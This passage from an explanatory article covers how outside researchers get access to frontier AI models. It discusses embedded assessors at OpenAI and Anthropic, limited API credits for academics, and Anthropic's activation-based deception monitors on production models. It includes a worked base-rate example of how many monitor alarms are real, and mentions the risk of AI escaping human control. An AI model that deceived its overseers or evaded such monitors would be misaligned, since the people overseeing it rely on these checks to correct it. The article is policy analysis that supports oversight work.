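| Transluce at OpenAI | Not mentioned | One report, under its own editorial control | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

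OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its terms don't amount to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that this work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

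The pilots are also short. Six weeks is long enough to review a set of tests, but it would be very little time to work out a mechanism in an unfamiliar model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper that Casper co-wrote, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### What an ordinary academic can get

The companies offer other researchers much less access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program have offered credits for the ordinary API. Researchers can use these credits to study a model's behaviour through prompts, but no amount of credit gives them access to its activations.

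Embedded posts aren't a realistic alternative for doctoral students, who would have to join a developer or one of the handful of organisations the developers chose. Working with an insider hasn't solved the problem either. Wu and Wei's study of probe scaling and Brauer and colleagues' study of hidden calculations each had a co-author at Anthropic, but both teams published results only on open-weight models.

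### Monitors that outsiders can't test

The gap between insiders and outsiders became more important in December 2026, when Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its production models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

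Anthropic's staff can therefore compare a monitor's output with what Claude then does in real use. Outsiders can build similar monitors for open models, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with lie-detecting probes on Kimi K3. But outsiders can't find out how often Anthropic's monitors miss something, or whether the monitors' text describes Claude's activity correctly.

Even with a published accuracy figure, outside researchers couldn't work out what share of a monitor's alarms are real, because that also depends on how common deception is. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 10 conversations in a million are deceptive, it will flag 9 or 10 of them along with about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. If 10,000 in a million are deceptive, almost half the alarms are real. Only people who can examine the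 production traffic know which case is closer, and for now only Anthropic and those it gives access can do that.

METR's six staff might be able to check some of this because they have access to internal tools. A public statement on whether the monitors worked as described would be useful, though readers would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

### Can a few selected assessors replace open study?

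Embedded assessors are better placed to answer some questions than any number of outside academics. They can examine unreleased models, training records and the company's own safeguards, none of which comes with downloaded weights. University researchers could learn little about whether OpenAI's training rewards deception by studying an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

Access limited to one outside team is a poor substitute for open access when the question is how deception works inside a model, or whether a method for detecting it is sound. Answers to such questions tend to need correction by people who weren't involved in the original work, as with the small networks trained on group operations. If Goodfire alone can examine an OpenAI model's internals, no second team can correct its findings, and Goodfire would have to find any mistakes itself.

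Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to verify a company against. Cotra also argues that safety standards can't develop from judgements whose basis nobody else can see. Interpretability doesn't yet have public, well-tested rules like those that let accountants work in private.

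The developer also chooses its assessors, what they may examine and whether to invite them back. Transluce can ask for more access during its stay, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The right to publish refusals gives Transluce some protection, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that an assessor given access can still disagree openly. Still, an organisation that hopes for a second, longer stay has a reason to be careful about how it uses its access the first time.

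A developer could allow some outside study by putting a retired model on a remote-execution service and keeping it there. Its architecture would be less valuable to competitors than a current model's, and its version would never change. Open models would probably be more capable by the time it was retired, so researchers would learn little about the most advanced abilities. But they could test whether the probes and circuits they have found in open models also appear in a closed model, which they now have to assume.
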